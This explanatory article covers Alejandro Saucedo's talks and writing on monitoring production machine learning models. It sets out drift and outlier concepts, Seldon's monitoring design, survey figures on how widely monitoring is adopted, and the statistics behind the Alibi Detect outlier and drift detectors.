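# Alejandro Saucedo on monitoring deployed machine learning: drift, outliers and governance in operation

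## Who is Alejandro Saucedo, and why does a deployed model need watching?

Alejandro Saucedo is a software engineer and AI policy adviser who works as a director at Zalando, a Berlin online fashion retailer. Since about 2019 he has given talks and written articles about what happens to a machine learning model after its developers finish building it. A machine learning model is a program that learns from past examples how to produce an answer, such as whether a photograph shows a truck or how many coats a shop will sell next month. It learns during *training*, and it is in *production*, or operation, once it handles real requests and people or other programs use its answers. Saucedo mainly covers monitoring in production, which means checking that a model in use still performs as its owners expect. Monitoring is part of MLOps (machine learning operations), the work of deploying, running and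 maintaining such systems.

### Career

In 2019 Alejandro Saucedo was chairman of the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning and had previously worked at Eigen Technologies, Bloomberg and Hack Partners, according to *Alejandro Saucedo*, his speaker page at the technology publisher O'Reilly. The Institute works on standards and good practice for AI development. Saucedo was later its chief scientist and is now its scientific adviser, and he has led its contributions to European Union policy, including the AI Act. By early 2020 he also worked at Seldon, a company that makes software for running models as services. FOSDEM's speaker page *Alejandro Saucedo* gave his title as director of machine learning engineering.

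Saucedo moved to Zalando in January 2023, according to The Org's profile *Alejandro Saucedo*. Conference biographies are consistent with that date. He was still at Seldon when he gave a 2022 talk at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. PyData's *Alejandro Saucedo* (2023) places him at Zalando by December 2023, in charge of a central data platform and a portfolio of more than ten products. PyCon DE & PyData's *Alejandro Saucedo* (2026) gives his current title as director of markets AI, data and platform, a role that covers the systems behind pricing, traffic and trading.

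In his talks from 2020 to 2022, Saucedo recommended monitoring while working for a company whose products included monitoring software, and his demonstrations relied on that company's tools. He has continued to make the same argument at Zalando, which runs models for its own shop.

Alongside these jobs, Saucedo has held several unpaid or advisory roles. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, has listed him as a member-at-large of its council, its highest governing body. The Org dates the role from May 2020. *Candidate for Member-at-Large* shows that he stood in 2024 for the term that runs to June 2028, and his 2025 and 2026 biographies still list a seat on the ACM's board.

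Saucedo has chaired two committees at the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. In 2022 he chaired one on Kompute, a project for computing on graphics processors, and by 2023 he chaired one on machine learning security. He said in a 2026 talk that he had started the security committee in 2017, but his 2022 biography lists only the Kompute committee, so 2023 seems the safer date, at least for his chairmanship.

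His biographies also describe him as an AI expert at the European Commission and the United Nations. The 2024 candidate statement links the UN title to a "High-Level Expert Group on AI", and The Org links it to the UN's advisory body on AI. However, the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* does not list Saucedo, so he was not a member of that body, whatever his expert role involved.

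### The talks

Saucedo's talks reuse the same material and extend it a little each time. *Meditations on First Deployment* (Saucedo, 2020), a talk at EuroPython, a European conference for Python programmers, was mainly about the professional responsibility of developers. Later that year, he gave the monitoring demonstration as a keynote at PyCon Hong Kong, using a simple model that classifies iris flowers. He then rebuilt it in writing in *Production Machine Learning Monitoring* (Saucedo, 2020), using a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes. In 2021, he presented the demonstration to monitoring specialists at FOSDEM, a conference on free software, in a talk also titled *Production Machine Learning Monitoring*. He added detectors for adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool a model. He presented the demonstration at EuroPython that July in *Production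 ML Monitoring* (Saucedo, 2021).

Other talks from the Seldon years dealt with speed and capacity. In *Accelerating ML Inference at Scale with ONNX, Triton and Seldon*, a PyData talk from October 2021, Saucedo showed how to make the language model GPT-2 run faster in production. He covered benchmarking at KubeCon Europe, a conference on the software that manages programs across many machines. Seldon's *Kubecon Europe* summarises his advice to test how a model service behaves normally, how it copes as requests increase, and how it fails under extreme load. Saucedo (2022) presented *Security in production machine learning systems* at a NeurIPS workshop on deploying and monitoring models.

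Since moving to Zalando, Saucedo has given talks that survey the whole field, starting at PyData Global in December 2023. On 1 April 2025, at one of the smaller events that accompany KubeCon Europe in London, Saucedo (2025) presented *The State of GenAI & ML in the Cloud Native Ecosystem*, a 25-minute session that the organiser's schedule does not label a keynote. Saucedo used recent industry surveys to point out gaps in tools and skills, and also covered generative AI, including guardrails and agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). In *MLOps 2025*, given that October at a Dublin conference for engineers who keep large services running, Saucedo (2025) concentrated on the step from having a model to having a reliable system around it. The most recent and most reflective talk is *Production ML across 2015-2035*, given at PyCon DE in April 2026. Saucedo divided the past decade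 into periods, reported that about half of organisations still do no machine learning monitoring, and offered predictions up to 2035, most of which he expected to get wrong.

### "Only begins once it's in production"

The 2020 article, the two 2021 monitoring talks and the 2026 proposal all include the sentence "The lifecycle of a machine learning model only begins once it's in production". At PyCon DE, Saucedo explained that the first outliers, single inputs unlike the data the model was trained on, appear after deployment. Then the model starts to drift and its accuracy falls. Eventually it has "expired", as he put it, and somebody has to replace it.

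Saucedo's sentence is better understood as a correction aimed at teams that treat deployment as the end of the work. Taken literally it is wrong, because a lot happens to a model before it is deployed. Janis Klaise, a colleague at Seldon, used safer wording in *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (2020), published the same year, writing that the lifecycle "extends beyond the deployment stage".

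In his 2020 EuroPython keynote, *Meditations on First Deployment* (available as a TIB recording), Saucedo described an imaginary team that has to automate loan decisions. The team takes about 8,000 past applications, trains a model once on a Friday afternoon, gets 99% accuracy and puts it into production, where it rejects everybody. Most applications in the sample had been rejected, so a model could score well by always saying no, but many real applications deserved approval. Monitoring would have caught this failure quickly, but the fault was there before deployment, and the team could have found it sooner by checking the training data. Saucedo recommends analysing the data and choosing better measures of success first, then monitoring the model once it is live.

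Saucedo does not claim the idea as his own. In his 2026 talk he dated it to around 2015, said it probably began earlier, and credited a paper by Google engineers with establishing it. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) borrowed the term "technical debt" from software engineering, where it means the extra work that early shortcuts create later. They argued that machine learning delivers useful predictions quickly but commonly brings "massive ongoing maintenance costs". The causes they listed included dependence on data from elsewhere, hidden feedback loops, configuration problems and changes in the external world. Saucedo showed the paper's well-known diagram, in which the machine learning itself is a tiny part surrounded by other operations. His contribution since the paper appeared has been to turn its diagnosis into demonstrations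 that engineers can run.

### A forecasting model from training to decay

An invented forecasting example makes the stages easier to follow. It is close to Saucedo's current work, since he includes forecasting among the Zalando systems in his 2024 ACM statement.

Suppose an online shop wants to know how many of each coat it will sell over the next four weeks. Its data scientists collect two years of records. For each coat and week, the records contain the inputs (price, season, number of visits to the product page) and the right answer, or *ground-truth label*, which here is the number sold. The scientists train a model on all but the last three months of records, then test it on those three months. Its forecasts are off by 10% on average. The shop is satisfied and puts the model into production. Every Monday the model issues new forecasts, and the buyers order stock accordingly.

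The 10% figure describes the past, and the shop has nothing newer for the first month because each forecast covers four weeks and its label arrives only when they end. Some labels never arrive. If the shop stocked 40 coats and sold them all, its records show sales of 40, though customers might have bought 70. The shop also faces a feedback loop of the kind Sculley and colleagues warned about. A forecast that is too low leads to a small order, which caps sales and makes the forecast look correct.

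In June a supplier's file lists a €40 coat at €4. The model has had no data on coats at that price and forecasts sales of 900. This input is an *outlier*, and the damage is limited to one product if somebody notices before the buyers place the order.

In September the shop cuts prices across half its range. Customers respond to a given price as they always did, but the model now receives low prices far more often than it did in training. This is called *input drift*. The forecasts may stay good if the training records included plenty of cheap coats, but with only a few, they are partly guesses.

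In November a rival shop starts offering free returns. A €40 coat with 1,000 page visits used to sell 50 units in four weeks. At the same price, in the same season and with the same number of visits, it now sells 30. This change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer is called *concept drift*. The model still forecasts 50, two-thirds too many, and the shop can't check that forecast until the four weeks are over. By then it has ordered stock based on three more forecasts with the same fault.

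Probability notation separates the two kinds of drift neatly. Write x for the inputs and y for the right answer. How often each combination of the two occurs is then

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

where P(x) is how often the inputs x occur, and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is once the inputs are known. The September price cuts changed P(x) and left P(y | x) alone, a case that statisticians call covariate shift. The rival's offer changed P(y | x) and could have left P(x) exactly as it was. Saucedo often says "concept drift" for drift of any sort, which is common among engineers. The narrow sense is worth keeping, because somebody who watches only the inputs would see the September change and could miss the November one entirely.

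The shop can fix the November problem by training a new model on newer sales. The late labels also delay this step, because the shop has to wait for enough weeks of post-November sales to train on. Meanwhile, it can correct the forecasts by hand or use a simpler rule. The same sequence starts again once the new model is deployed.

### Four reasons why models are harder to run than ordinary software

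Saucedo gives four reasons why a system like this is harder to operate than a conventional program. He named them in the EuroPython keynote and explained each in the December 2020 article.

Models often need specialised hardware, such as graphics processors, large amounts of memory, or chips designed for machine learning, and the mix can change over time. Saucedo points out that monitoring must show more than whether a processor is busy. Engineers need accurate usage figures that they can link to the particular algorithm responsible. He also said in his benchmarking talk that no single configuration of memory, processors and disk suits every model.

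A deployed model also has data dependencies. A single forecast for a coat may draw on a supplier's price file, a count of page visits and the output of another model, each with its own upstream sources. If the forecast looks odd, the cause may lie several steps back. An engineer has to trace the request through each step, using a record of what happened there, and know the business well enough to interpret that record. For example, a sudden fall in page visits might mean that customers have lost interest or that the counter has broken.

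Compliance adds rules about what an organisation must record at each stage, for instance for audits, and who may see those records. Saucedo notes that sometimes only a restricted group may see the monitoring figures themselves. This matters much more for loan applications than for coats, because the inputs that would explain an alert are people's personal details, which the engineer on duty may have no right to see.

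Reproducibility means being able to run something again and get the same result. If an auditor asks in December why the shop ordered 900 coats in June, the shop needs the versions of the model, price file and settings it used in June. Software developers routinely keep old code, but keeping the matching data and settings as well is more work. Some models also give slightly different results on each run, even with the same code, data and settings.

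Other software has these difficulties too. A bank's payment system also faces audits and depends on long chains of other systems, and in the keynote Saucedo called the four "very similar to the general challenges" of software. The difference is one of degree. The list also omits what is arguably the most distinctive problem, which is that a model can give wrong answers while the system appears to work normally. Saucedo's later list, at PyCon DE, partly covers this. He kept data dependencies and reproducibility, dropped hardware and compliance, and added security and the fact that models are probabilistic, meaning that their answers are estimates and some will be wrong even when everything works. A conventional program that breaks will often stop or return an error, but the coat model in November returns a plausible number on time from a healthy server, so a dashboard of error counts and response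 times would show nothing unusual.

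## How does Saucedo propose to monitor models, and how many organisations do it?

Saucedo set out his design most fully in the December 2020 article. The design starts with the monitoring that any online service has, such as counts of requests and errors. It then adds separate programs that receive a copy of all the model's inputs and outputs and check them for signs that the model is going wrong.

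### One photograph through the system

The model in the article sorts photographs from CIFAR-10, a public collection whose ten classes include cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the model takes in 3,072 numbers. It returns a probability for each class. Saucedo runs the model with Seldon's product Seldon Core, which runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines.

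Saucedo sends the service a photograph of a truck. The model gives "truck" a probability of 99.9%, and the service returns that answer to the sender. It also sends a copy of the input and output to an *event broker*, a program that passes messages to any program that subscribes to them. One subscriber stores the copies, and others calculate accuracy or look for outliers and drift. The subscribers work at their own pace, so the sender never waits for them. This matters because an outlier detector often needs more computing power than the model it checks.

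The drawback is that a warning arrives after the answer has gone out. This is harmless for the coat shop, because a detector could flag the €4 coat a few seconds after the model forecast sales of 900, and the buyers would still have time to stop the order. A system that approves card payments acts on the answer at once, so it would need a check before the answer goes out, which Saucedo's example doesn't have. That check would make customers wait a little longer.

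### Hundreds of models and the monitors themselves

Saucedo is concerned with organisations that run hundreds or thousands of models, which different teams have built with different libraries for images, text or tables. He points out that any developer could easily add an accuracy calculation to a single model's service. But if each team writes its own monitoring, the operations staff have to learn every system separately before they can make sense of an alarm.

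Saucedo proposes monitoring models through a standard interface. Seldon Core wraps every model with the same request formats, measurements and error codes, so a team can attach a ready-made monitor to a new model with a few lines of configuration. Engineers can also connect monitors to each other, for instance to send every input flagged as an outlier to a program that explains the model's answer.

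Saucedo adds that the monitors need the same governance as the models. An outlier detector is itself a machine learning model, trained on a particular set of normal data, and somebody chose the score at which it raises an alarm. If the shop starts selling shoes and nobody refits the detector, it may flag every shoe, and if somebody then raises the threshold to stop those alarms, it may miss the next €4 coat. An auditor would need to know which version of the detector was running, what data it was trained on and who changed the threshold. Saucedo makes the point about governance twice in the article but does not show how to do it.

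### Service metrics

Seldon Core measures how many requests a model handles per second, how long each answer takes (its *latency*), how many requests fail, and how much processor time and memory the model uses. Prometheus, an open-source database for measurements over time, collects these figures, and Grafana draws them as charts. If latency rises from 50 milliseconds to two seconds, an engineer can check whether traffic rose at the same moment or the model ran short of memory. Failures appear as ordinary web error codes, so operations staff can deal with them without knowing machine learning.

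Service metrics are cheap and available immediately, but they would not have revealed the coat model's wrong forecasts in November.

### Metrics servers and late labels

Checking whether predictions are right means comparing them with ground-truth labels, which may arrive weeks later. Seldon Core therefore stores each prediction under a unique identifier. When a label arrives with the same identifier, a program called a *metrics server* looks up the prediction, compares the two and updates its running totals.

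Suppose the shop also has a model that flags possibly fraudulent orders. As a test, the shop ships 1,000 orders whether or not the model flags them, and later learns from cardholders' complaints which ones were fraudulent.

| | Model flagged the order | Model passed the order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Genuine | 5 | 975 | 980 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all answers that were right: (5 + 975) / 1,000 = 98%. *Precision* is the share of flagged orders that were fraudulent: 5 / 10 = 50%. *Recall* is the share of fraudulent orders that the model flagged: 5 / 20 = 25%.

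The model was 98% accurate but missed 15 of the 20 frauds. A model that never flagged anything would have the same accuracy, because 980 of the 1,000 orders were genuine. High accuracy misled the loan team in Saucedo's 2020 keynote in the same way. Seldon's metrics servers report precision and recall alongside accuracy, and can break the results down by class.

The article does not demonstrate the hardest part of this. To keep the example simple, Saucedo skipped matching late labels to predictions and sent messages that already contained both the prediction and the right answer. He chose the messages so that the chart would show accuracy dropping from about 90% to 40%. The example shows that the dashboard responds to labels, but a real team still has to obtain them. In normal operation the shop would block the ten flagged orders and might never learn that five came from honest customers.

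### Explainers

An *explainer* is a program that queries a model to find which features of an input led to its output. Saucedo uses a method called anchors, from Seldon's library Alibi Explain. The explainer sends the model many versions of the truck photograph with different patches blanked out. It searches for a small set of patches, the *anchor*, that keeps the model's answer at "truck" whatever the rest of the picture shows. In this example, the anchor included the windscreen and the wheels.

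The explainer also reports precision and coverage. Precision here, unlike in the fraud table, is the share of altered photographs containing the anchor that the model still classifies as a truck. It was 1.0, so the classification never changed in the versions the explainer tried. Coverage is the share of all the altered photographs that contain the anchor. It was 0.2475, about what one would expect from an anchor of two patches if each patch had an even chance of staying visible.

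It is reassuring that the model relied on the wheels rather than, say, the road, but both figures describe the model's behaviour around one photograph, whether or not its answer is correct. If the model mistook a bus for a truck, the explanation could still have a precision of 1.0. Explainers are most useful for investigating a case that a person or another monitor has already picked out, especially since each explanation requires many extra requests to the model.

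### From dashboards to alerts

The 2020 article displays nearly all of its results on dashboards, which are useful only if somebody looks at them. In *The State of Production Machine Learning in 2024*, a talk for an online community of MLOps engineers, Saucedo (2024) recommended "observability by design", meaning that a team builds alerts into the system from the start so that people hear about problems without having to search for them.

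The alerts depend on *service-level objectives* (SLOs), which are stated targets for a running service. An SLO might require a model to answer 99% of requests within 200 milliseconds, and the system alerts an engineer if the service misses that target. SLOs can also control a *progressive rollout*, in which a new version of a model handles perhaps 5% of requests at first and gets a larger share only while it meets its targets.

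Saucedo's examples of targets were mostly about capacity, such as requests per second and graphics processor use. Asked about costs after the talk, he added that teams also need measures specific to machine learning, such as whether the data looks as expected for a use case like sales forecasting. He wanted the effort to match the risk, with subject experts helping to set the targets where a model could seriously affect somebody's finances or livelihood. If the stakes are lower, a team can limit a new model to a few users or have a person check its answers.

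ACM Queue, the ACM's magazine for software practitioners, published a more sceptical view in September 2025. In ordinary software, an engineer can send a service a test request and check for the expected reply, or set an alert on an SLO "and walk away". According to the article, "we can't easily reuse any of those classical approaches in ML". This seems too strong for speed and errors, where the same SLOs work for a model as for any other service, but the objection is fair for correctness. The shop could set a target that forecasts be within 10% of sales, but it couldn't tell whether a new version met the target until four weeks after the first forecasts. A rollout in 5% steps, with that wait at each step, would take most of two years.

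### What the Institute's surveys found

The main figures on adoption come from the institute that Saucedo advises, now called the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment and Safety. *The State of Production ML in 2024* (Institute, 2024) reported 177 responses from practitioners, and *The State of Production ML in 2025* (Institute, 2025) reported 135. Monitoring was the challenge that respondents chose most often in both years.

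| Share of those who answered each question | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Find monitoring a challenge | 45% | 42% |
| Monitor mainly with an in-house tool | 52% | 41% |
| Monitor mainly with Evidently, a packaged tool | 19% | 27% |
| Have an AI risk and governance function | 20% | 41% |
| Keep an inventory of AI uses and models | 17% | 21% |
| Use progressive rollouts | 30% | 27% |

Alibi Detect, the Seldon library that supplies the outlier and drift detectors in Saucedo's demonstrations, isn't in either year's list of monitoring tools. Some people may use it anyway, since a team that built its own system around the library would probably answer "in-house". Even so, the demonstrations don't seem to have made it a common choice.

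The percentages need careful reading because each has its own denominator. Between 64 and 135 people answered each question in 2025, and the tool figures cover only those who named a tool. Respondents also selected themselves, and the Institute says in its overview of the *State of Production ML reports* that the findings describe the respondents, not practitioners in general. Changes between years are particularly doubtful. The share of cloud users who named Amazon fell from 54% to 32% in a year, which probably reflects a change in respondents more than a change in Amazon's popularity. The 2025 respondents also came more often from companies with over 1,000 employees, which could account for some of the increase in governance functions.

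The surveys also suggest that Saucedo's architecture is more than many teams need. In 2025 only about 15% of respondents had more than 100 models in production. For 43%, fewer than one model in ten answered requests in real time, and the rest ran in batches. Saucedo said in both the 2024 and 2026 talks that small teams with few models can manage with much less. But a small team still needs to know which models it has. Saucedo said at PyCon DE that an AI inventory "sounds basic", yet only about a fifth of respondents had one.

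The Institute has also published lower figures from the same surveys. In Issue #365 of its newsletter, *The ML Engineer*, monitoring accounts for 16% of challenges, compared with 42% in the report. Respondents could choose several challenges, and 16% is monitoring's share of all the choices they made. The newsletter also reports that this share rose by two points, but the published figures give about 17% for 2024, so it did not rise. The Institute also wrote that 17% of organisations had a governance function and 9% had an inventory. Those are again roughly shares of choices, and the shares of respondents are 41% and 21%.

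### How many have no monitoring?

Neither report includes the number of respondents who do no monitoring, and Saucedo and the Institute have given different figures. Issue #359 of *The ML Engineer*, published in November 2025 while the survey was still open, put the share of organisations without monitoring at about 40%. Five months later, at PyCon DE, Saucedo said it was about 50%.

The survey seems to have offered "None" as an answer to its questions about tools. Juan Luis (2024), discussing early results in the Kedro software project's chat forum, noted that 18% had answered "None" for model serving, but the published list omits that answer. People without monitoring are therefore probably among those left out of the published monitoring results. The percentages allow a rough estimate of how many people were left out. If each person named one tool, the 2025 percentages fit 78 answers,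 which leaves 57 of the 135 respondents, or 42%, with no tool. The 2024 percentages fit about 90 answers, which leaves 49% of the 177 respondents with no tool.

By this calculation, "about 40%" is right for 2025 and "about 50%" is right for 2024, so Saucedo may have used the older figure in his talk or rounded up. Some of those left out may have skipped the question, which would make both figures too high. The newsletter also described the 40% as ten points higher than the year before, which looks like a mistake. The calculation gives a fall of about seven points, and the Institute had written earlier that fewer than half of practitioners had monitoring in 2024.

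A separate survey shows a much larger change in the same direction. *Machine Learning & MLOps*, from DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, found that 58% of respondents did not monitor models in 2024–2025. A quarter of all respondents had no model in production to monitor. Excluding them, at least 33 of every 75 respondents, or 44%, did no monitoring. A year later DataTalks.Club found 30% without monitoring and 17% without a model, which gives a minimum of 16% by the same calculation. Such a steep fall in one year suggests that the mix of respondents changed here too. It seems safe to say that a large minority of teams with models in production did not monitor them in 2024 and that the share has probably fallen since, but the data do not support a precise figure.

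Two academic studies, both independent of Saucedo and the Institute, looked at how people monitor machine learning systems. Naveed and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners’ Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners around the world about their strategies, difficulties and desired improvements. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups on current practice and its gaps. Neither study is designed to measure what share of organisations monitor their models, but both support Saucedo's view of why monitoring matters. Naveed and colleagues start from the unforeseen and sometimes dangerous behaviour of models in production, and Leest and colleagues start from the observation that such systems fail silently.

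### Saucedo's forecast for 2030

At PyCon DE, Saucedo said that monitoring was "still not cracked", because no product can simply be plugged in to cover every kind of model. His explanation for the slow progress in running models also applies to monitoring. Tools for traditional machine learning have to handle images, tables, text and many other kinds of data, while newer tools for AI agents advanced faster because they deal mainly with generated text.

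He hopes that a common standard will change this. He thought one might emerge in 2027, though he ranked this among his less probable predictions. He also welcomed the work of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the measurements that programs send out and has begun to cover generative AI. He expects monitoring to be ubiquitous by 2030, "hopefully 90%", and expects software to help diagnose failures and repair some of them itself by 2033.

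If 58% of organisations had monitoring in 2025, reaching 90% by 2030 would take a gain of about six points a year. This is close to the seven-point difference between the Institute's two surveys, but both relied on small groups of volunteers, which are a weak basis for a five-year forecast. Saucedo has been too optimistic about monitoring before. He wrote in *The ML Engineer* that in 2015 he would have bet on it being "much farther ahead" by the time he was writing.

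## How do outlier and drift detectors work, and what do they miss?

The detectors in Saucedo's demonstrations come from Alibi Detect, a Python library that his colleagues on Seldon's research team wrote. Its outlier detectors examine one input at a time, while its drift detectors compare a batch of recent inputs with *reference data*, a sample of normal data. Both can work without ground-truth labels, so they can raise an alarm weeks before anyone knows whether the model's answers were right. But an alarm raised without labels may have little to do with the model's accuracy.

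### Who made Alibi Detect, and who may use it

Seldon's *alibi-detect*, the library's download page, lists seven authors: Arnaud Van Looveren, Janis Klaise, Giovanni Vacanti, Oliver Cobb, Ashley Scillitoe, Robert Samoilescu and Alex Athorne. Van Looveren led Seldon's data science research, according to the speaker biography for Van Looveren's *Monitoring machine learning models in production*. Ecosyste.ms' *alibi-detect*, a project statistics page, lists 26 code contributors, with Van Looveren, Scillitoe and Klaise the most active. Saucedo is not among them, but he is one of six people credited as authors of Seldon Core.

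Alibi Detect was open source when Saucedo demonstrated it, but later versions are not. Seldon's *Licensing FAQs* explains that versions released since 22 January 2024 are free only for uses such as development and testing. Companies have to pay to use them on models in production, although non-profit educational institutions have a limited exemption. Each version becomes open source four years after its release. One reason Seldon (2024) gave for the change was "the threat of others benefitting from our efforts". The cost may help explain why the library was missing from the Institute's lists of monitoring tools.

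Development of Alibi Detect has slowed. The release notes of Alibi Detect (2024) list several versions a year up to 2023, but 20 months passed between version 0.12.0 in April 2024 and version 0.13.0 in December 2025. Version 0.13.0 was still the latest in August 2026. That month, pepy.tech's *alibi-detect* listed about 76,000 downloads in 30 days, including automated ones.

SiliconANGLE's *TrueFoundry acquires MLOps pioneer Seldon AI to accelerate enterprise agentic AI* (2026) reported Seldon's sale to TrueFoundry in June 2026. In *TrueFoundry + Seldon*, TrueFoundry's chief executive, Bajaj (2026), wrote that the company had acquired Seldon's "business and customers" and promised those customers continued support. The announcement does not mention Alibi Detect, whose future is therefore unclear.

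### How the outlier detector works

Saucedo's outlier detector is a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a photograph's 3,072 numbers into a shorter description, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the photograph from it. "Variational" means that the encoder gives a range of plausible values for each part of the description, and the decoder works from values drawn at random from those ranges.

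Engineers train the two networks together on normal photographs, without labels. The networks become good at rebuilding photographs of that kind and usually do worse on anything else. The detector measures how badly they did by the *reconstruction error*, the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt values:

error = (1/3,072) · Σ (original value − rebuilt value)²

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1. The error is 0.0025 for a photograph in which every rebuilt value is off by 0.05, and 0.04 for one in which every value is off by 0.2. A detector with a threshold of 0.015 would pass the first photograph and flag the second.

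The user has to choose that threshold. Seldon's *Deployment*, a worked example for the library, calls this "tricky" because the scores have no obvious meaning. The library can suggest a value if the user supplies a batch of inputs and states what percentage of them is normal. If the user says 95% when all of them are normal, the detector will flag about 5% of normal inputs from then on.

Saucedo tested the detector on ten versions of the photograph of a truck, each with more random noise than the last. The detector passed the first three and flagged the other seven. This shows that the score rises with noise, but the test was easy because autoencoders have trouble rebuilding random noise. It also used only one photograph.

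Other outliers are harder to catch. Klaise and colleagues wrote in 2020 that outlier detection on real data such as natural images was "far from solved". They cited studies in which models that estimate how typical an image is rated unfamiliar images as more typical than normal ones. An autoencoder could similarly miss a plain grey square, which may be easy to rebuild even though it shows none of the ten classes.

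A model can also classify an outlier correctly, as it did with the noisy photograph that the detector flagged in Seldon's example. Mistakes on ordinary photographs are more worrying, because an outlier detector has no particular reason to flag those photographs. The model in these demonstrations gets about 7% of ordinary test photographs wrong.

### Why most outlier alerts can be false

A detector that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alerts if outliers are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are outliers, and the detector catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of normal requests. On average, it would raise about 59 alerts, and about 50 of them would be false.

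- Of the 10 outliers, it flags 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 on average.
- Of the 990 normal requests, it flags 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 on average.

That makes 59 alerts, of which only 16% are real, so an engineer who investigates each one may soon start ignoring them.

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the detector miss more outliers. If it then wrongly flags 0.5% of normal requests and catches 80% of outliers, it gives about 8 true alerts and 5 false ones, and misses 2 outliers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed outlier could do. A shop might accept the misses for coat forecasts, while a hospital might prefer to check the extra false alerts that come with a lower threshold.

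### How the drift detector works

Drift is a change in a population of inputs, so a single input cannot reveal it. One dark photograph might have been taken at night, but if 1,000 photographs are darker than usual, something has probably happened to the camera. Saucedo's drift detector therefore collects requests from the event broker until it has a full batch.

Saucedo chose batches of 1,000 requests for the deployed detector, and Seldon's version uses 5,000. Larger batches reveal smaller changes but take longer to fill. A model that handles 50 requests a day would need 20 days to fill a batch of 1,000.

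The detector first reduces each photograph from 3,072 numbers to 32, the count given in Alibi Detect's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov data drift detector on CIFAR-10*. It uses an *untrained autoencoder*, which in practice is an encoder with random settings. Each of the 32 numbers, or features, is an arbitrary mixture of the pixels, but the detector computes them the same way for the reference data and the new batch. If the photographs change substantially, the values of at least some features should change too.

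For each feature, the detector then runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two samples of numbers. Coat prices make a simpler example than pixel mixtures. Let F(x) be the share of coats in the reference data that cost x or less, and G(x) the same share in the new batch. If 30% of the reference coats cost €50 or less and 55% of the new ones do, the gap at €50 is 0.25. The test finds the largest gap at any price:

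D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

Two samples from the same population differ a little by chance, so the test calculates a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least as large as D if nothing has changed. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the p-value is below 5%.

With 32 features, that rule gives far too many false alarms. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95³² = 81%. The features are mixtures of the same pixels, so they are not fully independent and the true figure is probably lower, but still much too high. By default, Alibi Detect applies the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. An alarm now requires at least one feature to have a p-value below 0.05 / 32 = 0.16%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a batch to at most about 5%, whether or not the features are independent.

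Saucedo tested the detector on clean photographs and on four sets that the library had corrupted with random noise, motion blur, extra brightness or pixelation. It reported drift for all four corrupted sets but not for the clean photographs. Saucedo then deployed the detector, sent it clean and corrupted photographs as requests, and displayed the results on a dashboard.

### How batch size and repetition affect the alarms

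The size of gap that triggers an alarm depends heavily on the size of the samples. For two large samples of n cases each, the threshold is approximately

D > √(−ln(p/2) / 2) · √(2/n)

where p is the corrected limit of 0.0016. The first square root is about 1.89. With 1,000 cases in each sample, D must exceed about 0.085, and with 100,000 it need only exceed about 0.0085.

Suppose price is one of 32 features that the shop monitors, and the share of coats at €50 or less rises from 30% to 32%. A detector with samples of 1,000 would usually miss this, while one with samples of 100,000 would almost certainly raise an alarm. The change probably doesn't affect the forecasts. The test checks whether two samples come from exactly the same population, and in a busy service they almost never do. A team with a lot of traffic could ignore p-values and set a minimum value of D for raising an alarm, though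 it would still have to decide what that minimum should be.

The Bonferroni correction also covers only one batch at a time, so a detector that checks one batch a day with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise an average of 1.5 false alarms a month.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census income records with no drift. The worst performer was the population stability index, a measure popular in credit scoring that sorts values into bins and compares the share in each. It raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days with 200. This is plausible because 50 records spread over ten bins should put only five in each, so chance alone can change a bin's share a lot.

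Singh's results for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test are harder to trust. Fourteen uncorrected tests at 5% each should give false alarms on about half of all days if they are independent, but Singh reports them on less than one day in 30. The counts are also identical with and without the Bonferroni correction, although Singh concludes that the correction reduces false alarms substantially.

### Large alarms with little harm, and the reverse

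Alibi Detect's documentation uses the same four corruptions as Saucedo's article and also reports the model's accuracy on each. The table shows how many of the 32 features passed the corrected threshold, based on the documentation's p-values.

| Photographs | Features showing drift (of 32) | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 93% |
| Extra brightness | 32 | 89% |
| Motion blur | 18 | 63% |
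| Pixelation | 1 | 37% |
| Random noise | 10 | 22% |

Extra brightness changed every feature but lowered the model's accuracy by only four percentage points, while pixelation changed a single feature and lowered accuracy by 56 points. An engineer who dealt with the strongest alarm first would therefore start with the least harmful problem.

The detector might have missed pixelation in a smaller test. The documentation compares 10,000 pixelated photographs with 5,000 reference ones, and the p-value of the one affected feature corresponds to a gap of about 0.037. With a batch of 1,000, the size Saucedo chose for deployment, the gap would have to exceed about 0.066 for the detector to flag drift. The random encoder might work better another time, but a detector that depends on one feature in 32 is a weak safeguard against a model that has become wrong most of the time.

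Concept drift is a more basic problem because it can happen without any change in the inputs. If the inputs stayed the same when the rival's free returns cut coat sales in November, F and G could differ only by chance. Monitoring the forecasts would not help either, since an unchanged model gives the same forecasts for the same inputs. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which proposes a drift detector for a type of model that works with tables, lists this kind of change as "undetectable without test labels".

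Real concept drift often leaves a trace in the inputs. The rival's offer might also reduce visits to the shop's product pages, for instance, and a drift detector could pick that up. But this would be luck, and the size of the fall in visits would be a poor measure of the forecast error.

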